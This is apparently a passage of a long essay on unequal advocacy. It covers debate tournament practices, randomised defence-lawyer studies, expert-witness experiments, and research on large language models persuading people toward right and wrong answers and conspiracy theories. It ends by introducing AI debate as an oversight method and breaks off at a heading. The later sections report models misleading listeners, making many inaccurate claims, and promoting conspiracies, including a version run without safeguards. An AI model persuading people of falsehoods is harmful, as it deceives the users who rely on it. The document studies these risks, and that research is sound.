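A listener who can tell that an advocate is sincere should therefore ask when he came to believe his position. If he held it before he had any reason to defend it, she learns something about how the question looked to one informed person. If he came to hold it while preparing the case, she learns little more than which side he was given. Assigning sides can leave both opponents sincere and surer of their positions than they were before the draw.

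### Surprise motions and published cases

Debaters care about unequal preparation because it can lose them tournaments, and they limit it in several ways. The simplest is the surprise motion, though it does not remove the advantages of broad knowledge and years of practice. Most tournaments also rotate sides. At the American championship, two teams that meet again in the knockout rounds must switch sides, and other pairs toss a coin unless they agree on sides. The rulebook of another American league, Stoa's *Tournament Time*, bans the coin toss because the choice of side is an advantage whichever side is stronger.

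When a topic lasts all season, teams know the motion in advance but may still face a case they didn't expect. Many American debaters therefore publish the cases they have already used, a practice called disclosure. Equality in Forensics, which offers free lessons to debaters, describes a shared website, openCaselist, where anyone can look up a school's cases. Under the championship's rules, a team that chooses to disclose should post an outline of its case before the debate or announce that the case is new. Official scouts then collect the missing information, starting with the teams about which least is known.

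Debaters disagree about whether disclosing cases and evidence helps small teams. Johnson (2021), in *Open-Source Disclosure in PF*, writes that open evidence offsets some of large programmes' advantage in coaching and resources. Supporters also say that big schools learn their rivals' cases anyway, so publication mainly informs everyone else. A commenter on *case disclosure part 2* (2010), a debate coach's blog post, doubted this, saying that large schools nearby might know a small team's cases but those across the country probably would not.

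The same coach, who had only two senior debaters, argued in *Case disclosure* (2010) that the practice favoured big schools. He assumed that each debater could write three good cases for each side. A squad of ten would have 60 cases, while his own pair would have 12, by a reader's count. The rules required teams to disclose only cases they had already used, so the big squad could use a new one in every round and never disclose anything useful. It would also have more people to study what his debaters had published.

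The reader, Ryan Ricard, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. A big squad would need 60 cases to surprise its opponents in every round with disclosure, but might need only ten without it, because all its members could share them. The coach of another small team thought that publishing every case in advance would be worse still, because two debaters would have to prepare against 30 cases each while their rivals had about one each. He wanted coaches to declare it unethical to share detailed notes on opponents' cases.

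None of them offered any results. One could start by comparing how small schools did before and after a tournament introduced disclosure, though schools also change for other reasons. Whoever benefits from disclosure, a team that could study a case beforehand has less excuse for failing to answer it.

### Why some debaters speak so fast

Newcomers to American policy debate often can't follow it, because the speakers read far faster than people talk. They do this mainly because judges generally treat an unanswered argument as conceded, however weak it is. Each extra argument therefore takes the opponents time to answer, and a team that can't answer them all may lose on one that nobody found convincing.

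The order of speeches makes this worse. Late in the debate, the negative side gives a nine-minute speech and, after a short cross-examination, a six-minute rebuttal. The affirmative side then has six minutes to answer all 15 minutes of argument. If the negative makes two arguments a minute, the affirmative has 12 seconds for each of the 30 arguments, or about 30 words at an ordinary 150 words a minute. Speaking twice as fast gives it 60 words for each, but if the negative also doubles its speed, it makes 60 arguments and the affirmative is back to 30 words. Neither side gains when both speed up, but a side that slows down alone will lose.

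This resembles the Gish gallop, except that an unanswered point hurts a policy team because convention treats it as conceded, whereas Gish's opponents had to worry about what an audience would suspect. Policy debaters also have some protection that those opponents lacked. They exchange their evidence electronically, so the other side can read what it can't catch by ear, and the championship's rules forbid debaters to gain an advantage by reading a source so unclearly that others can't tell which parts they read. Even so, a conceded point is poor evidence about the topic, since the other team may have spent its 12 seconds on something else.

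## How much the lawyer changes the verdict in court

Some criminal courts assign lawyers to defendants by rota, much as a debating tournament assigns sides by draw, so different lawyers argue similar cases. The lawyers may have months to prepare, and a defendant who loses may spend his life in prison.

Unless a rota assigns lawyers to clients, it is hard to tell how much a lawyer contributes, because lawyers and clients choose each other. A lawyer with a good record may be very skilled, or may attract clients who would have won anyway. Abrams and Yoon explain in *The Luck of the Draw* (2007) that adjusting for the recorded features of each case doesn't solve this, because lawyers and clients also know things that aren't in the court records.

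### Every fifth murder case

About 95% of murder defendants in Philadelphia cannot afford a lawyer. From April 1993, a court clerk logged these defendants and assigned every fifth one to the Defender Association, a non-profit office of salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rule to compare the two kinds of lawyer in the cases of 3,157 people charged between 1994 and 2005.

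Many defendants changed lawyers after the assignment. Only 59% of those assigned to public defenders still had one by their formal arraignment, an early court hearing, while 16% of the others had acquired one. Those who switched may have had unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by their original assignment. Of those assigned to public defenders, 19.5% received life sentences, compared with 26.2% of the rest, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. But the assignment had raised the chance of having a public defender by only 44 points. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives the estimated effect of having a public defender, which is a reduction of about 15 points in the chance of a life sentence.

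After adjustment for differences between the defendants, public defenders were estimated to reduce life sentences by 16 percentage points (62%), murder convictions by 11 points (19%), and expected time in prison by 2.6 years (24%). They made no clear difference to the number of charges on which their clients were found guilty, and about 80% of defendants in each group were found guilty of at least one charge.

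The figure for life sentences is much more reliable than the figure for murder convictions. It hardly changes with the adjustments, and it holds among people charged together in the same case. Without the adjustments, the effect on murder convictions is only 5 points, which could easily be chance. Even the adjusted estimate of 11 points would not pass a stricter test that accounts for the number of outcomes examined.

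The results depended heavily on random assignment. When Anderson and Heaton analysed the same cases using the method of most earlier studies, which adjusts for visible differences but ignores the original assignment, the effect on murder convictions disappeared and the effect on life sentences shrank by more than two thirds.

### Preparation or performance

The public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty than defendants assigned private lawyers, 28% of whom did so. Anderson and Heaton think the public defenders persuaded more clients to admit lesser charges and so avoid a murder conviction and a life sentence. Better arguments to juries therefore explain at most part of their clients' better results. The public defenders must also have lost a smaller share of the cases they took to trial, since both groups were convicted at the same overall rate. They may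 have argued better or been better at choosing which cases to try.

Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges and lawyers to find out why the results differed, and pay was one explanation. An appointed lawyer received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial or $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. Extra hours of preparation therefore earned nothing, and five days of trial could pay as much as all the preparation. If they had worked the hours usual in federal death-penalty trials, a pair of appointed lawyers would have earned just over $2 an hour.

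The judges who appointed these lawyers also had conflicts of interest. The money came out of the court's own budget, and judges with heavy caseloads had reason to prefer lawyers who filed few motions and called few witnesses. Lawyers who wanted more appointments had reason to work that way, though one of them denied that this affected his colleagues' work.

Most appointed lawyers practised alone and needed a judge's permission to hire an investigator or an expert. The public defenders put two lawyers on every murder case, with investigators and specialists in clients' backgrounds, and could hire experts without asking. Their colleagues could also tell them when a defence was weak. One appointed lawyer described a "defense lawyer syndrome", in which a lawyer working alone comes to believe his case is much stronger than it is. Tournament debaters also overrate their assigned side after preparing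 it for 15 minutes.

Some of the appointed lawyers thought they were at least as good in the courtroom as the public defenders. If they were right, preparation accounts for the whole difference. But they were judging themselves, and Anderson had worked for the Defender Association for eight years, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the court records.

Two other studies, which Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) summarise in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, also suggest that effort matters. Landon (2024) found that after a statewide cut in appointed lawyers' hourly pay, dismissals became 5.5% less likely and incarceration 6.5% more likely. The cut wouldn't have made any lawyer a worse speaker, though it may have driven better lawyers away. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) found that defendants did better with lawyers they had hired themselves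 than with appointed ones. They attributed this more to appointed lawyers having less incentive to work hard than to less able lawyers taking appointments.

A cleaner test would assign investigators to a random half of the same lawyers' cases. To isolate the effect of courtroom performance, a study could have different lawyers present the same finished case file to several mock juries. None of the studies of real courts described here does either.

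### Lawyers in the same office

Abrams and Yoon followed 76 public defenders in Las Vegas through 11,866 felony cases that began between 2003 and 2005. Pay and resources can explain much less here, because all the lawyers worked for the same office. The office assigned them to hearing dates months ahead, before anyone knew which cases would come up.

Clients of a lawyer with ten more years in the office received sentences 17% shorter, a reduction of 1.2 months from an average of about seven. The rank of a lawyer's law school made no measurable difference. The effect of experience could come from practice, the more obvious explanation, or from weaker lawyers tending to leave, which would make the veterans better on average even if nobody had learned anything.

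Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile were 14 points less likely to be locked up than clients of one at the 10th percentile, when the average was 39%. Some of that gap is probably luck. With about 156 cases per lawyer, chance alone would put roughly 10 points between those percentiles if all the lawyers were equally good. A statistical test did show that the lawyers really differed, and Abrams and Yoon's follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (2008), found that knowing who the lawyer was doubled how much of the variation in sentences they could explain. (The 2007 article gives the gap in sentence length as 1.2 months in one place and 5.8 in another, so it is safer to rely on the incarceration rate.)

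Mikdash and colleagues studied 180 private lawyers in Travis County, Texas, whom the county assigned to minor criminal cases by an alphabetical rota. They corrected for luck by pulling each lawyer's estimated success towards the average, most strongly for lawyers with few cases. Courts dismissed 53% of the charges, and moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points.

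In Texas, unlike in Las Vegas, the better lawyers were slightly less experienced. They were also less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. One possible reason is that these lawyers had volunteered for appointed work, and the most successful experienced lawyers had better-paid work and didn't volunteer. Race, experience and education together explained only 8% of the differences between lawyers, so credentials would be a poor guide to the skill gap in a Texas courtroom.

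### Two people arrested together

San Francisco provides a closer comparison, because people arrested over the same incident often get different kinds of lawyer. The public defender's office usually represents only one of them, since they may want to blame each other, and the court pays private lawyers to represent the rest. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?* (2022), compared 7,164 such defendants and found that those with a public defender were 6.4% less likely to be convicted and 22% less likely to go to prison.

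The assignment was not random, because a public defender had about an hour to read the police reports, talk to the defendants and choose one. She could have chosen whoever had the better case, but her choices had no detectable relation to age, race, criminal record or the seriousness of the charges. Another problem is that helping one defendant may hurt the other. If the public defender persuades the prosecutor that her client only drove the car, the man accused of planning the robbery may be worse off, and both effects will look like her skill in the comparison.

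The effects were smaller in San Francisco than in Philadelphia. Pay may explain this, since state guidelines say that private lawyers who take these cases should earn about as much as comparable public defenders. But most of San Francisco's cases were much less serious than murder, so we can't attribute the difference to pay alone.

Studies without such assignment are harder to interpret. Shinall's *Slipping Away from Justice* (2010), which Anderson and Heaton list among the attempts to work around the selection problem, found that the prosecutor's skill affected outcomes more than the defence lawyer's. This is plausible, but prosecutors' offices may give their best lawyers the most important cases. The win rates of specialist advocates before the US Supreme Court have the same weakness, because specialists can turn down cases and clients with strong cases may seek them out. That court also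 mostly decides what the law means, so a win there is little evidence about disputed facts.

### More accurate verdicts or just fewer convictions?

A lower conviction rate is good for defendants, but it doesn't necessarily mean the verdicts are more accurate. Better lawyers may find the witness who clears an innocent client, or they may help a guilty one avoid conviction. To show how different these possibilities are, the table applies the Philadelphia conviction rates, 56.5% and 45.5%, to 1,000 imaginary defendants, 600 of them guilty of murder and 400 not.

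| Lawyers | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | How many times likelier a conviction is if the defendant is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker lawyers | 450 | 115 | 2.6 |
| Better lawyers who save only innocent clients | 450 | 5 | 60 |
| Better lawyers who save only guilty clients | 340 | 115 | 2.0 |

Convictions fall from 565 to 455 in both of the last two rows, but in one a conviction becomes very strong evidence of guilt, and in the other it becomes slightly weaker evidence than before. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where from conviction rates.

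A Las Vegas case illustrates the more favourable reading. Roberto Miranda was charged with a stabbing in 1982, and an inexperienced public defender represented him. The jury convicted him and he was sentenced to death. In 1996 the Nevada Supreme Court overturned the conviction because his lawyer had been ineffective. Miranda then sued, alleging among other things that the lawyer had failed to investigate the case, and the county paid him $5 million. According to Abrams and Yoon, the reforms that followed included the random assignment that made their study possible.

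In the Texas study, the top tenth of lawyers helped Black defendants more than White ones, mostly by getting charges dismissed before trial. This extra benefit came from charges that are hard to prove, such as disorderly conduct. For charges where the evidence is usually clear, such as drug possession, it was too small to distinguish from zero. So good advocacy may matter most when the facts are in doubt, but in those cases it would help both innocent defendants and guilty ones who are lucky that the evidence is weak.

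Randomly assigning lawyers can show that some verdicts were wrong, even when nobody knows who was guilty. If each case has one right verdict and every verdict is right, two groups of similar defendants should have the same conviction rate. A gap of 11 points means that the two groups' error rates add up to at least 11%, so they average at least 5.5%. The true average could be higher, since wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals can cancel out in the totals, and the 5.5% minimum is no more certain than the 11-point estimate.

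To learn which lawyers produced the errors, researchers would need another way to find out the truth. They could run DNA tests on all the surviving evidence from cases with randomly assigned lawyers, then compare error rates between the two groups. Testing only the prisoners who ask for it would leave out everyone who was acquitted. The trial record is also a poor substitute. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out in 1984 that a bad lawyer may fail to put into the record the evidence that would show how much the client was harmed.

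Mock trials avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what happened, as in the staged theft used to study rehearsed witnesses. But a mock lawyer with an afternoon to prepare can't show what months of investigation would have found.

These studies also show roughly how large skill gaps are in practice. A fall from 56.5% to 45.5% is a change of 0.44 in log-odds, far below the lead of 3 that made a favourite's win almost no evidence. If t is 1, a judge who starts at 50% should move to 69% after a win by a side with a 0.44 lead, compared with 73% after a win between equals. But 0.44 is the average difference between two groups of defence lawyers, not the gap between the defence and the prosecution. If most cases are so clear that no lawyer could change the result, the effect in the others must be considerably larger.

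### Should the lawyers find the facts?

In the adversarial procedure of English and American courts, each side gathers and presents its own evidence. In the judge-led procedure common in continental Europe, an official does much more of the investigating and questioning. The verdict there should therefore depend less on which side has the better lawyer, though it depends more on how careful the official is.

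The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared the two approaches in experiments in the 1970s. People who expected one side to be right were less likely to decide on that expectation alone when the case was presented adversarially. In another experiment, law students played lawyers who had to buy facts about a case. When the early facts went against their client, students in an adversarial role searched harder than students in a neutral one.

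The weaker side's extra effort is a good thing if the early facts were misleading. But when they were representative, it gave the judge a more balanced picture than the truth justified. Thibaut and Walker also found that people tended to regard the adversarial procedure as fairer. This is a reason to use it, but not evidence that it reaches the right answer more often.

The economist Gordon Tullock thought adversarial trials wasteful because one side is usually spending money to mislead the court. He preferred a system that spends most of the money on a neutral investigation. The economic models of effort and truth discussed earlier support part of his complaint, since when both sides spend equally, the result can be the same as if both had spent less. But a neutral investigator who settles on the wrong suspect has no opponent with a reason to prove him wrong. A trial has much the same problem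 when the defence lawyer has done no work.

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter described an inequality that a better speaker can't remove. Some parties, such as insurance companies and prosecutors' offices, are in court all the time. He called them repeat players, as opposed to people who may have only one case in their lives. A repeat player knows the officials, keeps experts at hand and can write its contracts with future disputes in mind. It can also settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a useful rule, in which case its record of wins will overstate how often it is right.

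A person accused of murder usually lacks this advantage. A public defender's office partly makes up for that by putting a repeat player on his side, which may account for much of what the defendants in Philadelphia gained.

### What courts do about unequal lawyers

The most direct remedy is to provide a lawyer for anyone who can't pay for one, as American courts must in serious criminal cases. All the defendants in the Philadelphia comparison had this right, so it doesn't guarantee equally effective lawyers. A convicted person can complain that his lawyer was ineffective, but under *Strickland v. Washington*, the 1984 case in which Marshall dissented, he must show both that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that it probably affected the result.

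Anderson and Heaton reviewed 40 death-penalty cases in which courts had found Philadelphia's appointed lawyers ineffective, and again found a pattern of poor preparation. In one, the lawyer had never met his client before the trial and remembered only one phone call, which lasted less than half an hour. These failures were serious enough to be proved in court. It is much harder to challenge an ordinary lawyer who does slightly less than a good one would have, and the court usually has no way of knowing what he missed.

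Paying lawyers to prepare should help more than reviewing their preparation afterwards. In 2012 Philadelphia raised the flat fee for a lead lawyer in a death-penalty case to $10,000, whether or not the case goes to trial, which removed the financial incentive to choose a trial. The city kept its old fees for other murder cases. Shem-Tov suggests adding a second public defender's office, as Los Angeles has, for defendants whom the first can't represent.

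Letting defendants choose their appointed lawyer may not help if every case pays the same. According to an article from the American Economic Association, lawyers may accept a few hard cases when assignment is random, because everyone has the same chance of getting them. If defendants choose, some lawyers can expect more than their share of hard cases, and will want more money or have less reason to work on them.

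Disclosure rules address unequal information. American prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the accused, and the parties to a civil lawsuit can demand documents from each other. This gives the weaker side facts it could not have found alone, but its lawyers still have to read the material. If a company hands over a million pages to a lawyer with no assistants, it has obeyed the rule, but the disclosure does little to make the two sides more equal.

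A burden of proof, by contrast, deliberately handicaps one side. Suppose the prosecution leads by 2 in log-odds and t is 1. It will convict 95% of guilty defendants and 73% of innocent ones, so a conviction is only 1.3 times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A burden of proof that takes 2 off the prosecution's log-odds lowers these figures to 73% and 27%, which makes a conviction 2.7 times as likely if the defendant is guilty. But it also lets 27% of guilty defendants go free, rather than 5%.

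The same burden applies when the defendant has an excellent lawyer. If the two sides are equally matched, this burden reduces convictions to 27% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. A conviction is then strong evidence of guilt, but someone who thought the defendant was 50% likely to be guilty should still think guilt 43% likely after an acquittal.

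## When an expert persuades a novice

Even when the lawyers in a trial are evenly matched, the expert witnesses on both sides know far more about their subject than the jurors do. This knowledge might favour the truth, because it gives an expert more true things to say, but an expert who wants to mislead people also knows which mistakes they are likely to make.

### Two experts who know the answer

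Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, studied this with problems from the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Students had 60 seconds to choose between two answers. A right answer earned them 50 cents, a wrong one cost them 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing. Before choosing, they heard from two other students acting as experts. The experimenter showed both experts the correct answer, and each then recommended "a" or "b", truthfully or not. One expert gained 50 cents for each student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered incorrectly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. The students knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert gained from their right answers.

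The table shows estimated average earnings per problem, in cents, under some of the rules that Boudreau and McCubbins tried. The weaker students had SAT maths scores below the group's median. Hard problems are those that fewer than half of the students solved on their own.

| Rule | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
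| Two opposed experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Experimenter corrects every lie | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Experts exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |

A student who answers every problem earns an average of nothing by guessing and 50 cents a problem by always being right. Average earnings of 7 cents a problem therefore correspond to 57% correct, and 35 cents to 85%. (One of the figures is above the maximum because they come from a regression.) Hearing two opposed experts did not help the weaker students at all. If one expert says "a" and the other says "b", a student who can't do the problem is no better off than before.

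The $15 penalty worked because a lie could earn an expert at most $5.50 with the usual audience of 11 students, so both experts did better by giving the correct answer. With this penalty, the weaker students earned almost as much as the stronger ones. Surprisingly, a $1 penalty worked nearly as well, although a successful liar could still gain $4.50 after paying it.

Some other results are harder to explain. Students lost an average of 9 cents on hard problems when the experimenter corrected lies only half the time and fined nobody, but gained 43 cents when anyone caught lying was also fined $1. The two rules are similar, so a difference that large may partly reflect which problems came up under each.

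The last row of the table is the closest to a debate. Each expert had three chances to give a reason or answer the other's, and the students read a transcript before choosing. This raised the weaker students' earnings from 7 cents to 27. But the improvement came on the easy problems, which most students could solve without the experts' arguments. Earnings on those rose from 25 cents to 45. On the hard problems, earnings were 13 cents without reasons and 12 with them. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that most students couldn't follow the reasons on hard problems, or that the experts started accusing each other of lying.

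These experts had only just seen the answer and may not have understood why it was right. A real expert could explain it better or mislead people more effectively.

### The same persuader for true and false answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether the truth is easier to argue for. In an online quiz with 1,242 people, the same persuaders promoted right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. Some quiz takers chatted with a human persuader during the quiz, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker picked the answer they were promoting.

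People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Human persuaders raised this by 7.8 percentage points when they promoted correct answers and lowered it by the same amount when they promoted wrong ones. Claude raised it by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5.

These figures make false arguments look more powerful than they were, because people who are already right 70% of the time have more room to get worse than to get better. Measured in log-odds, Claude's arguments had about the same effect for correct answers (0.69) as for wrong ones (0.65), though DeepSeek's still had more effect for wrong answers (0.80) than for correct ones (0.51). Averaged over true and false persuasion, quiz takers scored 70.2% with human persuaders and about 69% with Claude, roughly what they would have scored with no persuader.

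The listener's prior knowledge seems to matter. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology students 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and had them rate their confidence. The students then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers gave it. On the questions students felt least sure about, the model persuaded 76% of them to change to the right answer and 82% to change to the wrong one. That difference could easily be chance, and a second experiment also found no advantage for the right answer on such questions.

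Each student's first conversation, however, was about a question they had answered confidently. When the model disagreed with them in that conversation, it persuaded 84% of students if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result makes sense because, unlike someone who is guessing, someone who is confident and right often knows something that conflicts with a false argument.

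Conspiracy theories provide a third test. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 21%, and the effect was still there two months later. In that experiment, the AI argued only against the theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

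In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o did about the same. In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but raised it by only 4.6.

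The next table shows each persuader's effect when arguing for the truth divided by its effect when arguing for a falsehood. For the conspiracy theories, arguing against the theory counts as arguing for the truth.

| Persuader | Measure | For the truth | For a falsehood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans (Liu and colleagues) | Change in accuracy, points | 7.8 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | Change in accuracy, points | 12.2 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
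| DeepSeek v3 (Liu and colleagues) | Change in accuracy, points | 8.3 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.5, unsure listeners (Jones and colleagues) | Share persuaded | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.5, confident listeners (Jones and colleagues) | Share persuaded | 84% | 57% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Costello and colleagues) | Change in belief, points | 12.1 | 13.6 | 0.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o (Costello and colleagues) | Change in belief, points | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.1 |
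| GPT-4o told to be accurate (Costello and colleagues) | Change in belief, points | 11.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Only the two GPT-4.5 ratios are likelihood ratios, because they compare how often people changed their minds. Suppose a listener thinks an adviser who disagrees with her is as likely to be right as wrong. If he persuades her, she should still put the chance that he is right at about 50% if she was unsure of her answer, but raise it to 60% if she was confident.

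The largest ratio, 2.4, came from requiring GPT-4o to be accurate rather than from listeners getting better at spotting falsehoods. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory accurately, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, its effect was only about 3 points smaller than when it argued for the truth. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that supported a false conclusion.

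The fourth experiment, which used newer models, confirms that the effect depends heavily on the speaker. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23.2 points when assigned to argue for them and lowered it by 17.1 when assigned to argue against them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points even among people it was supposed to convince. A listener who doesn't know how a developer trained its model can't tell which kind of model she is talking to.

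### Many claims, some of them wrong

Differences in skill are easier to see than differences in truth. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short written debates on subjects such as school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards their opponent's view, so the listeners were the other debaters rather than a neutral judge.

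When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the odds of greater agreement with it were 81% higher than with a human opponent. That is 0.59 in log-odds, a little more than the 0.44 gap between the two groups of lawyers in Philadelphia. Without the details, its advantage was 22%, which could be due to chance. The original article also concluded that the details themselves made GPT-4 more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The debates were about questions of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether being right would have helped.

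Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes an AI model persuasive. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Of eight strategies, providing plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's moral values moved opinions less than that simple instruction did.

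But the models that made more factual claims also got more of them wrong. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to concentrate on information, and 78% otherwise. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive.

AI models also appear to be more persuasive than the best human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research on them, and then tried to change people's minds in text conversations for cash prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online. AI models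 moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Of these debaters, 43 came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching added 1 point, which could be chance. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much extra rehearsal helps people who are already skilled.

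Holding the AI to the debaters' speed and length made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37.

A typical conversation in the first of these experiments lasted 14 minutes, too short for anyone to check 37 claims. The listeners don't seem to have noticed which ones were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI's effect on the people the researchers could reach again also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

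### What happens when somebody answers

In most of these conversations, the listener heard only one side. The psychologists Schmid and Betsch designed an experiment to test how a reply affects an audience. Participants read about an invented disease called dysomeria and a recommended vaccine against it, then watch a mock television discussion in which one side attacks vaccination and the other defends it. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* uses the same scenario.

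Some research suggests that audiences are worse off when no opponent replies. According to *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, people who hear someone deny the science can become less favourable to vaccination and less willing to be vaccinated, and a rebuttal can reduce these effects.

*A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* gives the example of an opponent who demands that vaccines be 100% safe. The advocate can answer with facts about how safe vaccines are, or point out that no medical product is ever 100% safe. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* reports that the two kinds of reply work equally well. A listener needs no medical training to see that the demand is unreasonable, but she has to take the safety figures largely on trust. If both replies persuade her equally, her agreement doesn't show that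 she has checked anything.

The effect of a weak opponent is less clear, because comparing a competent reply with silence does not test a bad reply. A bad reply could do more harm than none if the audience takes it as a sign that no answer exists, as Chambliss's audience may have done with the butterflies.

Like Gish's record, these experiments don't vary which side is right. The advocate for vaccination was right in every version of the scenario, so the experiments can't show how well a skilled speaker would rebut a true claim. Costello and colleagues came closer to filling this gap. In their first experiment, an AI argued for a conspiracy theory, then participants learned that it had misled them and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, researchers corrected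 false claims that an AI had made against a theory, and people remained just as sceptical of the theory.

So a good correction did move participants toward the truth, even though the original arguments had been about equally persuasive for and against it. But the corrector was always honest, and the participants knew that somebody had just deceived them, whereas in a debate each side claims to be correcting the other.

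### When being persuaded is evidence

Large changes of mind may be better evidence than small ones. In the first conspiracy experiment, the average change was about the same size whether the AI argued for or against the theory. But 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A large change was therefore 2.3 times as likely when the AI argued for the truth.

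Novices can also judge an expert better when they find out afterwards who was right. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser was either right about four questions in a row or wrong about all four. It then tried to talk students out of a correct answer that they were, on average, 95% confident in. The adviser that had been wrong succeeded 21% of the time when students had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation. It succeeded 48% of the time when they had not, which was no less often than an adviser that had always been right.

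Goldman thought a record of being right might be a novice's best evidence, but it can also make her easier to deceive. Among students who saw the answers, the adviser with the perfect record talked 67% out of the correct answer. Across all the groups, the adviser misled students more often when it could argue for the wrong answer (42%) than when it only stated it (17%).

Penalties for lying work in a laboratory because the experimenter knows the answer. A court usually doesn't, so it can punish only the lies that somebody later exposes, and those penalties don't apply to an expert who is honestly mistaken. Martire (2023), in *In What Way Are You Qualified?*, notes that misapplied forensic science contributed to more than half of the wrongful convictions that the Innocence Project, an American legal organisation, has helped to overturn with DNA evidence. Because these are all wrongful convictions,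 they don't show how often forensic experts are right, but they do show that a jury can find an expert convincing when the method behind the testimony is poor.

Martire contrasts such cases with the 1992 film *My Cousin Vinny*, which a US Deputy Attorney General once cited as a reason to trust juries with expert evidence. Mona Lisa Vito, an out-of-work hairdresser from a family of mechanics, testifies that the defendants' car could not have left the tyre marks at a crime scene. She spots a trick question about an engine, explains which cars could have made the marks, and says that her conclusion is a fact. A juror who knew nothing about cars would have found her testimony just as impressive if she had made up the details. The jury gets better evidence when the defence recalls the prosecution's own expert and he agrees with her, because he knows enough to have found a mistake and the side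 that called him would have liked him to find one.

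## AI debaters of unequal strength

Vito's testimony became better evidence when an expert from the other side checked it. Researchers who study AI debate try to create the same kind of check, usually by having one model argue both sides. They often describe the participants as stronger or weaker, but these terms can refer to three different gaps.

The debaters may be stronger than the judge, which makes oversight necessary. Both debaters may get stronger together, as when a developer replaces the model on both sides with its successor. Or one debater may be stronger than the other. This last difference, the skill gap g, largely determines how strongly a win counts as evidence. Most experiments vary the strength of the judge or of both debaters and keep g at zero, so we can't use their results to predict what happens when a strong debater meets a weak one.

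### The first experiments

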